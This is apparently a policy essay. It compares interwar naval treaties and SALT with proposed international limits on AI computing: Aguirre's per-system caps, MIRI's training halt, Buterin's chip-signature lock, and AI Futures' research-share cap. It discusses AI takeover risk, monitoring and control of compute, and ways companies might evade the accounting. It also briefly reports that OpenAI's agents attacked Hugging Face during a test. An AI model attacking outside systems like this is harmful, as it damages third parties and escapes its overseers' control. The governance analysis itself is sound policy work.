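In Japan, the navy's chief of staff had demanded 70 percent of American strength. The compromise gave Japan almost exactly that for cruisers, destroyers and submarines combined, but only about 60 percent in heavy cruisers once the Americans had built all of theirs. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, Prime Minister Hamaguchi needed the Emperor's help to get the treaty approved. A gunman shot him six weeks later, and the treaty's opponents later stripped its supporters of influence in the navy. By 1935 Japan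 was demanding parity with Britain and the United States. Both refused, and the Japanese delegates walked out of a second London conference on January 15, 1936.

Britain, the United States and France signed another treaty that March, which limited the displacement and armament of each ship but set no national totals. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2019), it lowered the maximum to 8,000 tons for new cruisers and 14 inches for battleship guns. The gun limit would return to 16 inches unless all five Washington powers signed by April 1937, and Japan never did. Other clauses let the signatories depart from the limits as the danger of war grew.

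The limits on quantity expired before the limits on quality, probably in part because a maximum ship size applied equally to every navy, whereas national totals ranked them. Governments had come to treat the ratios between these totals as a measure of status as well as safety, which is why Japan wanted parity and the others wouldn't grant it.

### Treaties or budgets

Historians disagree about how much the treaties restrained building, because governments also wanted to save money. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) calls the wish to save money a principal reason for the Washington conference. Japan spent more of its budget on its navy than on anything else, and neither Japan nor Britain could afford a naval race, though the United States could. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) argues more generally that arms control usually reflects a state's existing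 willingness to limit its weapons rather than creating it.

Events after Geneva support this view. Britain had no treaty limit on cruiser numbers, yet by late 1927 it had decided to build only one of the three planned for the next year, Time magazine reported. Winston Churchill, then in charge of Britain's finances, thought economics was the real limit on navies and treaties were a welcome extra. In the United States, Congress had authorised eight large cruisers but at first paid for only two. The Naval Institute's history suggests that hopes for another conference may explain this. If so, some of the restraint that seems to have come from the budget came from the prospect of a treaty.

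The main evidence that the treaties worked is that governments stopped ordering battleships but kept ordering cruisers on the same tight budgets. They also scrapped ships as the treaty required, and Japan abandoned a plan for eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers that its parliament had already approved. A 2025 opinion article from the Libertarian Institute, *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy*, cites the naval historian John Jordan's argument that the Washington treaty achieved its limited aims and served all the signatories fairly well. But the treaties may not explain all of the difference between battleships and cruisers. Submarines had done great damage in the war, and American bombers had sunk an old German battleship in a 1921 test, so some people already doubted that battleships were worth the money.

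A reasonable reading is that budgets held down total spending in the 1920s and the treaties changed what the money bought. According to the Naval Institute's history, it is now generally agreed that the treaty system reduced defence spending and improved relations between countries, but did not stop navies from competing over design. The system also depended on favourable conditions. By the mid-1930s governments had begun to see spending, even on warships, as a way out of the Depression, so the savings that had made limits attractive no longer mattered as much. President Franklin Roosevelt persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred ships over eight years.

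### Missiles and warheads

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a five-year agreement on offensive missiles as part of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It limited the number of launchers but not how many nuclear warheads each missile could carry, which was the opposite of the 1922 cruiser rule. The United States could have 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union 1,607 (Kieninger 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*). The starting levels for missiles on submarines were 656 and 740. Each side could add some by retiring older launchers, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*.

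The limit on launchers restrained the Soviet Union, which had been adding about 200 land-based missiles a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). But the United States had not added any launchers since 1967. It was instead fitting its missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile drop several warheads on separate targets. In June 1972 a White House official put the American total at about 5,900 warheads on 1,710 missiles, or about three and a half per missile, against 3,700 Soviet warheads. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974 and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. In some American intelligence projections, those missiles would carry as many as 14,000 warheads by the mid-1980s.

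The negotiators knew about this gap. In 1969 Gerard Smith, who led the US arms control agency, warned President Nixon's advisers that if you leave weapons out of an agreement, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels." Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, wanted to leave MIRVs out because they expected the United States to win that part of the race. Kieninger describes how Kissinger shaped the American offer of a MIRV ban so that Moscow would refuse it. The offer required inspections on Soviet soil and allowed production but banned testing, which the United States was about to finish. Moscow's counter-offer banned production but allowed testing, which would have let the Soviet Union catch up.

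American tests of MIRVs began in 1968, before the SALT I talks opened. The agreement left both sides free to continue the move to MIRVs, and Kieninger argues that it spurred the race. The next agreement, SALT II, which the United States never ratified, would have capped missiles with multiple warheads at 1,320, according to EBSCO's *SALT I and SALT II treaties*. Once either side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type would have counted towards the ceiling.

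### When competition moves

The cruiser and missile cases work the same way. A country's strength in a weapon depends on how many it has and how much each can do. If a treaty limits only one of these, a rival that still wants to get ahead will spend on the other. If it limits both, the rival can spend on a different weapon or on a better design within the limits.

A cap on one kind of weapon achieves less when an uncapped kind is a good replacement. Cruisers were a poor replacement for battleships. The 1930 treaty allowed the United States 180,000 tons of heavy cruisers, less than a quarter of the capital ship tonnage it had given up. The navy would have retired some of the scrapped ships anyway because they were old, but the treaties still seem to have prevented more building than they diverted to other kinds of ship. Extra warheads were a much better replacement for extra missiles, because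 a missile with several warheads could hit several targets.

A cap on AI capability resembles the cruiser rule of 1922. Developers could respond by running more copies, though these replace a more capable system well mainly where the work divides into separate jobs. A cap on the number of copies resembles SALT I, because developers could let each copy think longer, as the superpowers put more warheads on each missile. A limit on total computing is closer to the tonnage ceilings, though better software would still get more out of each chip, as naval designers kept getting more out of 10,000 tons.

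### Where ships differ from AI

Warships were unusually easy to limit. There were so few capital ships that the Washington treaty named each one, and nobody could build one quickly in secret. The 1930 treaty allowed three years to build each of the last American heavy cruisers and required each navy to notify the others within a month of laying a keel. A country that broke the limits would therefore have given its rivals time to respond.

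Anyone with spare chips can start or stop an AI instance in seconds, so a government could keep to a limit on instances for years and then exceed it a hundredfold in an afternoon if it already had the chips. Chips and data centres are more like warships, in that data centres are large, expensive and slow to build. If a treaty limited the chips themselves, a country that left it would need time to acquire more, although how well outsiders could count chips is a separate problem.

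Chips are also far easier than ships to switch between uses. The Washington treaty let navies convert a few unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, which took major construction work. It also prohibited countries from preparing merchant ships in peacetime to carry weapons, except by strengthening their decks for small guns. A data centre can run customer service software in the morning and weapons research in the afternoon, with no visible change to the building. A rule that covered only military AI would therefore leave most of the computing capacity in place.

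The incentives also differ. Governments paid for battleships out of taxes, so a limit saved them money, and even then it lasted only about 15 years. Companies buy most AI chips hoping to profit, so a limit would cost them and their customers income. Any international limit on total computing would also face the dispute that ended the naval system, because some countries would have to accept a smaller share than their rivals.

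## Proposed treaties that limit computing per system or in total

Several researchers and campaigners have proposed international agreements that would limit AI by limiting the computing it uses. Some would cap the computing behind each AI system without limiting how many systems people run, much as the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not the number. Another would cut the total computing available worldwide for a year or two.

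### A ceiling on each system

The most detailed per-system limit is in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Aguirre argues that governments should prevent anyone from developing AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and above all superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He wants limits on computing to keep AI from becoming too powerful or running too fast.

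The chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes two limits. The total computing behind any output of an AI model could not exceed $10^{27}$ FLOP, more than any developer had used to train a model at the time. A running system could not exceed $10^{20}$ FLOP/s, a speed at which it would take 116 days to perform $10^{27}$ operations. Developers would have to report any model above $10^{25}$ FLOP or $10^{18}$ FLOP/s, at first with quarterly estimates and later with cryptographic proof attached to each output.

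Aguirre equates $10^{18}$ FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100 chips, so the ceiling would be about 100,000 chips. If the rule counted 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs about twice as fast, the ceiling would be about 50,000 chips. A treaty would have to specify which kind of operation it counts.

In the rollout he sketches in the essay's *Appendixes*, the United States first asks companies that operate there or use American-made chips to stop any training run that might exceed $10^{27}$ FLOP. It then negotiates with China and other countries that make advanced chips to create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency could lower the limits as software improved, or raise them if developers could show that doing so was safe.

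### What counts as one system

How much such a ceiling restrains AI depends on what counts as one system. Aguirre starts from a single output, such as a paragraph of text, and counts every computation that could have changed it. The count includes the computing used to generate the paragraph, to train the model, and to run any other AI that contributed to the input. If a small model was trained on a large model's answers, its total therefore includes the computing used to train the large model. When it is unclear whether one computation affected another, Aguirre assumes that it did.

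The running speed comes from comparing one output with the next. If $C(O)$ is the computing behind an output, and a system produces $O_1$ at time $t_1$ and $O_2$ at time $t_2$, then

$$\text{running speed} = \frac{C(O_2)-C(O_1)}{t_2-t_1}$$

Training counts towards the total but cancels out of the speed, because it contributed equally to both outputs.

Aguirre gives no explicit rule for adding up separate instances of one model, and his definitions lead to different answers. If two copies translate unrelated contracts, neither can change what the other writes, so they are two systems under his definition, each with its own ceiling. But he also approximates a model's running speed as the total speed of the cluster of chips that runs it. A cluster running 10,000 unrelated copies is one system by that measure.

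If each copy of a model counts separately, the speed limit hardly matters. A copy of GPT-5 writing 45 tokens a second probably performs between 4.5 and 27 trillion operations a second, and the limit is roughly 4 to 22 million times higher.

Copies that exchange messages would count as one system, because one copy's work can then change another's output. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 separate systems would have merged into one as the agents read their shared message board. An operator could therefore struggle to tell how large its systems were at any moment.

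Even very large groups would fit under the ceiling, however. If each token that OpenAI's 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents wrote took as much computing as a GPT-5 token, the whole group ran at $4 \times 10^{16}$ to $2.5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s, below the speed at which developers would have to report. If their unreleased model needed ten times as much per token, the group still ran at no more than a fortieth of the ceiling. These estimates leave out the computing the agents used to read text, which could add a good deal.

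Aguirre also stops counting earlier AI work once a human has significantly changed the input. If an employee rewrote a report from one group of agents before giving it to another, the second group would not have to count the first group's computing. A company could therefore keep its groups legally separate by putting managers between them. That might suit Aguirre, who wants people to stay in charge, but it would not limit how much AI the company ran.

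### How many workers fit under the ceiling

Suppose that a regulator took the strict view and counted a company's whole fleet of instances as one system. In a day, the fleet could perform

$$10^{20} \times 86{,}400 = 8.64 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

Epoch AI estimated that all of OpenAI's inference in autumn 2025 used about $10^{25}$ FLOP a day, or a median of 7 million digital workers. The ceiling would therefore allow about 6 million.

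This figure assumes that the fleet is as efficient as OpenAI's was then and does only tasks that GPT-5 could do. Because Epoch's estimate is so uncertain, the true number could be anywhere from about 350,000 to 260 million. The figure also assumes that the regulator counts operations the chips actually perform. If the ceiling applied to their much higher rated speed, as Aguirre's approximation suggests, it would allow only 50,000 H100-equivalents (about a tenth of what OpenAI was using for inference), or about 700,000 digital workers.

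The limit on total computing might restrict a fleet further. If all of its work fed into a shared memory, each output would depend on more computing than the last, and at full speed the total would reach $10^{27}$ FLOP within 116 days. The fleet would then have to clear its memory or rely on people to rework what it had produced.

But nothing limits the number of fleets. If each fleet used just enough chips to perform $8.64 \times 10^{24}$ operations a day at OpenAI's efficiency, 30 to 40 fleets would have used all the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Together they would have supplied 175 to 230 million digital workers, as many as the same chips would have supplied with no ceiling.

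The per-system limit therefore restrains large groups of copies that share information, such as a swarm working on AI research. This fits Aguirre's main aim of preventing a runaway to superintelligence. But the limit does little to restrain copies working on separate jobs, where extra copies add the most. A company could automate much of an industry, or a government much of its civil service, without any system coming near the limit.

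Aguirre accepts part of this. He writes that a limit on computing probably won't prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low. He relies on liability law to prevent such AGI. Developers of highly autonomous, general and intelligent systems would have to pay for any harm the systems did, whether or not they were at fault, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. He hopes companies would then hold off building full AGI until they could make it safe.

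Such a law could slow the spread of human-level AI workers by making them legally risky. However, he would exempt systems below a computing threshold of at most a tenth of the caps. If lawmakers set the threshold at a tenth, a fleet of 600,000 digital workers could be exempt, on the same assumptions as before.

### Stricter thresholds

Other proposals set lower limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey from the Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals for enforcing international agreements on AI, four of which specify thresholds. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would ban training above the same threshold as Aguirre's proposal but set a running limit ten times lower. It would also put a single international body in charge of all frontier AI development. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above $10^{25}$ FLOP. *An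 International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the lowest thresholds.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Running banned above | Licensing, reporting or monitoring starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | $10^{27}$ FLOP | $10^{20}$ FLOP/s | $10^{25}$ FLOP or $10^{18}$ FLOP/s |
| Miotti and colleagues | $10^{27}$ FLOP | $10^{19}$ FLOP/s | $10^{25}$ FLOP or $10^{17}$ FLOP/s |
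| Al Ramiah and colleagues | $10^{25}$ FLOP | none | none given |
| Scher and colleagues | $10^{24}$ FLOP | none | $10^{22}$ FLOP or 16 H100-equivalents |

Miotti's limit on running AI systems would allow about 600,000 digital workers if a whole fleet counted as one system. OpenAI's inference in autumn 2025 was more than ten times that limit. But a developer could stay under the limit by dividing its fleet into separate systems, as it could with Aguirre's limit.

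Under the rule in the last row, anyone may run a group of chips larger than 16 H100s, but only in a facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025 and, at OpenAI's efficiency, could have done the work of about 230 digital workers. The rule would therefore apply to university laboratories and fairly small companies as well as the large developers.

These proposals often use "cap" to mean a limit on training. Miotti also helped draft an earlier treaty. A forum post about it, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, uses "global compute cap" to mean a ban on developing AI systems above a certain threshold. The draft's main provision doesn't limit the world's total computing, although the name might suggest that it does.

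### An agreement that stops training but not running

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably lead to catastrophe. Their proposed agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computing to train as the agreement would allow, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the proposed limit. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms and chips, which would let developers build more capable models with less computing.

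Scher and colleagues want people to be able to keep using existing AI models, and inspectors would check whether chips were running those models or training new ones. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a facility would have to close if inspectors could not verify how it used its chips. These rules would not limit how many instances of an existing model its owner may run.

It is unclear whether the agreement would cap the production of new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten list such caps among its policies, and a strict cap would eventually limit the world's total computing. MIRI says the agreement would require chip factories to be monitored and would close any that its technical body can't monitor.

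A halt to training could increase the amount of AI that people run. In December 2025, OpenAI used half of its computing for inference, which would have supported about 13 million digital workers. If the agreement stopped most of its training and research, OpenAI could use the other half for inference too and run about 25 million. That number could keep growing as the company bought more chips.

Scher and colleagues are mainly concerned with the risk of AI takeover, but they expect a halt to also help with mass unemployment, geopolitical instability and misuse. Their agreement is a strict capability cap without a scale cap, so it would slow any power shift that depends on more capable models. It would do much less about shifts that need only more copies of present models, such as the spread of AI through programming work.

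They also considered a stricter agreement under which governments would dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke that agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. With the chips still in place, it could attempt superintelligence before others had time to respond. They chose the more permissive design to preserve the use of existing models and make the agreement politically easier to adopt, and they rely on monitoring and enforcement to deal with the shorter warning.

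This choice works only if governments act early enough. Once developers have trained a model that could do catastrophic harm just by running, or could automate much of AI research, Scher and colleagues think governments would have to control inference too, which would take more invasive measures. Eight months after they published, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The attack was nowhere near catastrophic, but it required no further training. If a treaty came into force after models had become much more dangerous than those agents, it would need rules that the current draft leaves out.

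### A temporary cut for everyone

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the only proposal in this section that would directly reduce total computing, in *d/acc*, a January 2025 post on his website. The title stands for his view that people should speed up technologies that protect them, such as vaccines and computer security, without giving more power to central authorities. Critics had told him that governments also needed to slow down the dangerous technology, because superintelligence might arrive before those defences were ready.

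His first choice was to make people liable for harm that AI causes. If he became convinced that something stronger was needed, he would want the world to be able to cut available computing by about 90 to 99 percent for one to two years. Governments would prepare the means in advance and use them only at a critical moment, such as when near-superintelligent AI began doing things that risked catastrophe.

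He suggests building a lock into industrial AI chips. To keep running, a chip would need signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the bodies could not choose a smaller cut of, say, 50 percent. The size of the cut would depend mainly on how much of the world's computing had the lock, since consumer devices would keep working.

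Cutting the world's computing by 90 to 99 percent would have reduced OpenAI's 7 million digital workers in autumn 2025 to between 70,000 and 700,000. It would slow economic, military and scientific uses of AI, including AI research. If computing grows 3.4-fold a year, Epoch's figure, a 90 percent cut would return it to its level about two years earlier, and a 99 percent cut to its level nearly four years earlier.

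The chips would still exist, though, and could all restart once the signatures resumed. If factories kept adding chips at the same rate of growth through a two-year pause, the world would end the pause with nearly twelve times as much computing as before. The sudden shift that the pause had prevented could then happen. Much would depend on what people did with the time. Buterin thinks a year of emergency effort could be worth a hundred years of complacent work, but he offers no calculation, and researchers would have to spend that year without most of their AI tools.

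In principle, a worldwide cut treats countries equally, because each loses a similar share of its industrial computing. Buterin contrasts this with a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to race ahead and then in effect force China to accept limits on how many chips it runs. A worldwide cut would also make cheating more rewarding. If computing were cut by 99 percent, a country that had kept 1 percent of the original total outside the scheme would have about as much as everyone else combined.

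One critic called the plan naive without military enforcement, according to the cryptocurrency site Coinlive. Buterin replied that the plan would be daunting, but so is almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI. He doesn't present it as a lasting solution. In his post, he says he expects that what takes a supercomputer at one time will probably run on a laptop five years later.

### Military computing

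The proposals treat armed forces very differently. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI, and he expects any government that passes a safety law to exempt its own. He therefore wants signatures that work for every chip or none. If the signing bodies could approve chips one at a time, they would face pressure to approve the army's first. Buterin would rely on random inspections to catch governments that try to obtain chips that run without signatures.

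Aguirre would apply his limits to every country that hosts AI, and he criticises the European Union's AI Act for exempting military systems. He wants China and the United States to decide independently not to build superintelligence and then join others in an agreement with strong verification. Yet an army could stay within his limits and still run millions of human-level AI analysts and engineers in separate systems. Liability law, which he relies on to restrain AGI, would do little to prevent this. Buterin says his own liability proposal doesn't solve the problem of militaries and others who are above the law.

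MIRI's agreement would ban the states that sign it from developing superintelligence themselves, and finding secret government projects is one of the main purposes of its inspections and intelligence-gathering. But armed forces could continue to use existing models under the rules as MIRI describes them. As a first step toward the agreement, the two governments would jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This would restrict one kind of military use but not the number of copies used for others. An army that ran large numbers of copies would also have to do so in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. Armed forces would probably resist giving foreign inspectors that access, especially where AI drafts their war plans.

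If other measures have failed and there is credible evidence that a country or group is trying to build superintelligence, the agreement also allows its members to carry out limited cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. Members that did so would have to explain their reasons publicly, minimise harm to others and stop once the work had stopped.

### Surveillance and control

All of these plans would give someone new powers over computing, and their proponents expect objections. Aguirre argues that enforcement would not require mass surveillance, because so few companies make advanced AI chips. Only clusters of about 1,000 H100s or more would have to report. The reports could show how much computing a cluster had done without revealing its data or models, and outsiders could inspect the reporting software.

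That addresses worries about privacy better than worries about control. Under Aguirre's plan, a "governor", by default the company that sold the chips, could refuse a customer permission to continue. He suggests that several governors could share this power. He admits that, within a country, the scheme would look much like nationalising computing. He still prefers it to a merger between governments and the leading AI companies, which would give governments control of the most powerful AI itself.

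In Buterin's scheme, nobody could use the signatures to punish one company or country, because every chip needs the same signatures. But each of the three bodies could stop the world's industrial AI by refusing to sign. A body could threaten to do this to get something unrelated, though carrying out the threat would shut down its own supporters' chips too. The weekly check is also meant to make it hard for governments to extend the lock to laptops and phones, because Buterin thinks ordinary people would find it very annoying.

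MIRI's plan would be the most intrusive in normal times. Authorities would monitor small clusters of chips and track researchers, probably thousands or tens of thousands of them, partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse these powers for authoritarian ends, but argue that the present course is much worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They note that the US government already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research, and they propose safeguards such as narrow legal powers and shared international control.

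This argument depends on how likely superintelligence is. People who expect it within a few years may accept a good deal of monitoring to prevent it, but those who doubt that it is coming would see new government powers with little to gain. The comparison with a company-controlled superintelligence would do little to persuade them.

The restrictions on research are partly meant to limit surveillance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the threshold of 16 H100s would have to fall below a single chip within three years to cover the same models, and consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They think monitoring those would be wrong, so they propose slowing the research instead.

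The United States and China would hold control at the international level, as the first members of an executive council that decides unanimously, so either could block a decision. MIRI also wants on-site inspectors from both countries to approve any training run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. The thresholds are the same for every country, which avoids the national ratios that Japan came to resent in the naval treaties. But other countries would be joining a system that two rivals run, at least until the council expanded.

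MIRI argues that a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could make the agreement effective without every country's consent. Leaving would be hard, because a country would have to give twelve months' notice, during which the others could take steps to make sure it did not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence.

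## The AI Futures proposal to limit the share of computing spent on research

MIRI's agreement would free chips for running AI as a side effect of stopping training. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, proposes deliberately moving chips from research to serving customers. Two of its researchers, Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen, published the plan in November 2026 as *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, where "pacing" means delaying the date at which AI reaches a given level of ability. AI companies would publish how they divide their computing, let outside auditors check the figures, and limit the research that makes AI more capable to a small share of the total. The plan would not limit a company's total computing or the number of AI copies it runs.

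### How the accounts would work

A company would log every job on its chips in a database, along with the GPU-hours the job used (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour). Each entry would record who started the job and which chips it used. For a research job, the entry would also point to the code and data, and to the AI agent that launched the job if a person hadn't. For a customer's request, the entry would list the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later trained on the result.

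The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and have AI and human reviewers sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities research if it helps at all to make AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. The category covers training new models, experimenting with algorithms, producing training data, and the company's own use of AI for any of these. They admit that they can't define the category precisely, but they think the exact boundary matters little so long as nobody can greatly advance capabilities with work outside it.

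The company would publish the split, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 research projects that it had classed as not advancing capabilities. An independent auditor would check all this. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry penalties. They would first put the figures in the safety frameworks that large developers publish under SB 53, a California law, and later move them into financial disclosures or a regulation with real liability.

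Their colleague Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any way of pacing AI, except switching the chips off, needs accounts like these. For example, if a rule made companies wait before using a new model in their own research, a company could break it on chips that nobody was monitoring.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the plan with an invented company before and after it limits its research.

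| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Research that doesn't advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The columns add up to slightly less than 100 percent, probably because of rounding. About 70 percent of the computing moved out of capabilities research goes to customers, and the rest goes to safety research and misuse monitoring.

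### Where a year's delay comes from

In the version on the group's blog, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 forerunner of the plan, describes a test of a stricter split in the AI Futures Model, the group's simulation of how automated research speeds up AI progress. Companies would have to spend at least 70 percent of their computing on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish, which leaves 5 percent for capabilities. The modellers assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of computing on capabilities would. They started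 the limits at the point where AI can fully automate software engineering, and used the median assumptions of two of the group's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

A much cruder calculation gives about the same delay as Larsen and Dean's estimate. If a company's total computing grows by a factor $G$ each year, and research's share falls from $s_0$ to $s_1$, then research computing falls back to its level of some time earlier:

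$$\text{setback in years} = \frac{\ln(s_0/s_1)}{\ln G}$$

OpenAI's computing rose about 17-fold in two years, or 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, cutting the share spent on research from 64 to 15 percent would set research computing back by just over a year. The delay to overall progress could differ, because progress also depends on researchers and on how much of the research AIs do themselves. Capping a share is a weak limit because the total keeps growing, so after about a year the company would have as much research computing as it had before the cap.

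Another weakness, according to the AI Futures Project, is that keeping the share constant adds most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and more capable AIs could help with safety research.

A limit on American companies alone would also reduce their lead over China. The AI Futures Project put that lead at four to eight months in August and guessed that China would take about a year to catch up if American development halted, since much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could no longer follow so closely. It concludes that restricting American companies' computing would shrink their lead but probably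 not eliminate it. One reason is that each step up in ability takes several times more computing than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its computing falls behind less than one might expect. For the same reason, a cap on research has to be severe to slow progress much.

### Errors, evasion and the law

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic accounts would be reliable if a company had a strong motive to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then, but nobody has yet tested this design on a company trying to evade it. If the 6 percent is a share of all computing, a company that reported 15 percent for research might be using 21 percent. By the crude calculation above, the setback would shrink from just over twelve months to nine or ten.

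A company could keep work out of the log, mislabel it, or have somebody else do it. Dean and Larsen worry most about the use of outside computing and about capabilities research filed under another heading. Both can happen without an outright lie, because staff with a target to meet will tend to give ambiguous work the convenient label. In an example from the August post, an outside firm could use a company's model to produce training data and then send the data back, and the accounts would show this as serving a customer. The post proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' records.

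Some technology companies may soon have external auditors for model safety. Six that signed a White House accord on AI have agreed to hire them by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The commitments listed in the article cover safety, internal controls and review by company boards, but not how companies divide their computing.

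Companies that agreed among themselves to limit research could run into antitrust law. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that others could characterise such a deal as competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation. Shifting computing away from research would increase what customers can buy, which might help against the charge of restricting output, but the proposal is meant to slow innovation. An act of Congress would settle the antitrust question. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* judged in December that an AI bill could probably find the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes pacing, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

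### What happens to the freed chips

In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of computing that serves customers rises about 2.7-fold, from 19 to 51 percent. Epoch AI estimated that the world's inference capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, and at that rate the increase would normally take about ten months. A measure meant to delay more capable AI by a year could therefore make present AI spread about ten months sooner.

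Suppose a company had the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had in December 2025 and ran its models as efficiently as OpenAI did that autumn. It could supply its customers with nearly 5 million digital workers using 19 percent of its chips, or about 13 million using 51 percent. OpenAI probably had less room to expand, because it was already using about half of its computing for inference. If all of that inference served customers, and everything outside a 15 percent research allowance went to them too, the customers' share could rise only from 50 to 85 percent, or 1.7 times.

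The August version would encourage deployment more strongly, because it sets a minimum share of computing for customers as well as limiting research. At 70 percent for customers and 5 percent for capabilities research, a company would have to use 14 more chips to serve customers for every chip it added to capabilities research, so it would have a reason to find customers for those 14 chips at almost any price.

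The total number of copies at work would rise by less than the number serving customers, because some of the computing that companies now spend on research already runs AI agents. The cap would partly transfer that AI labour from the companies to everyone else. It would also hold back research into making models cheaper to run. If a year's delay meant missing a twofold gain in efficiency, for example, customers would end the year with only about a third more AI work than without the cap. But deployment would still surge at first, because the extra chips would become available at once, while the lost efficiency would build up gradually.

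### The case for spreading existing AI

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, would welcome such a surge. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote that governments should first decide at what point automated AI research becomes severely risky. If companies passed that point, governments should give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI faster.

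AI Futures wants any policy to interfere only with the development work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible or, ideally, speed it up. It also wants a policy to have few drawbacks or be useful even if the feared risks never appear. This is partly because it isn't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks. It also worries that a public backlash against AI's disruptions could lead to crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

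They are more cautious than Dean and Larsen about compulsory disclosure. They would like companies to disclose more about how much of their own research they have automated, but would limit legal mandates mainly to information about managing risks.

Companies would also find a research limit easier to accept than a cap on all computing, because they could earn money by serving customers with the chips they can't use for research. ChinaTalk still expects American companies to suffer financially.

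Concern about the concentration of power is also an argument for the limit. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said it would be much better for the world if AI companies automated other jobs first and their own last. He fears a wide gap between the AI available to the public and the AI that a few companies or a government keep for themselves. In Dean and Larsen's example, the company initially spends more than three times as much computing on improving its AI as on serving customers. Under the limit, outsiders get more than half of the computing, and the company has less opportunity to pull far ahead of everyone else.

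### The case for slowing deployment as well

The same shift of computing from research to customers could make AI more likely to displace workers or upset the military balance. Displacing workers takes enough copies of a model that can already do the job, and the shift would make those copies more plentiful and probably cheaper. A large employer would find it easier to replace its staff. Customers also include armed forces and intelligence agencies, so a defence ministry that wanted another million AI analysts would find it easier to buy them. Deployment spreads AI beyond the companies that build it, but mostly to buyers who can pay for a lot of it.

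An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, proposes limiting both how capable AI is and how much of it is run. It would put a hard cap on a company's research computing, a progressive tax on research below the cap, and a separate cap on individual training runs as a backstop. It would also tax the deployment of AI systems above a certain capability level, so that a government could control how fast they displaced workers. The essay argues that each measure should apply where the harm arises, so a limit on research suits dangers that could appear suddenly, such as AIs that pursue goals of their own, and a tax on deployment suits mass unemployment.

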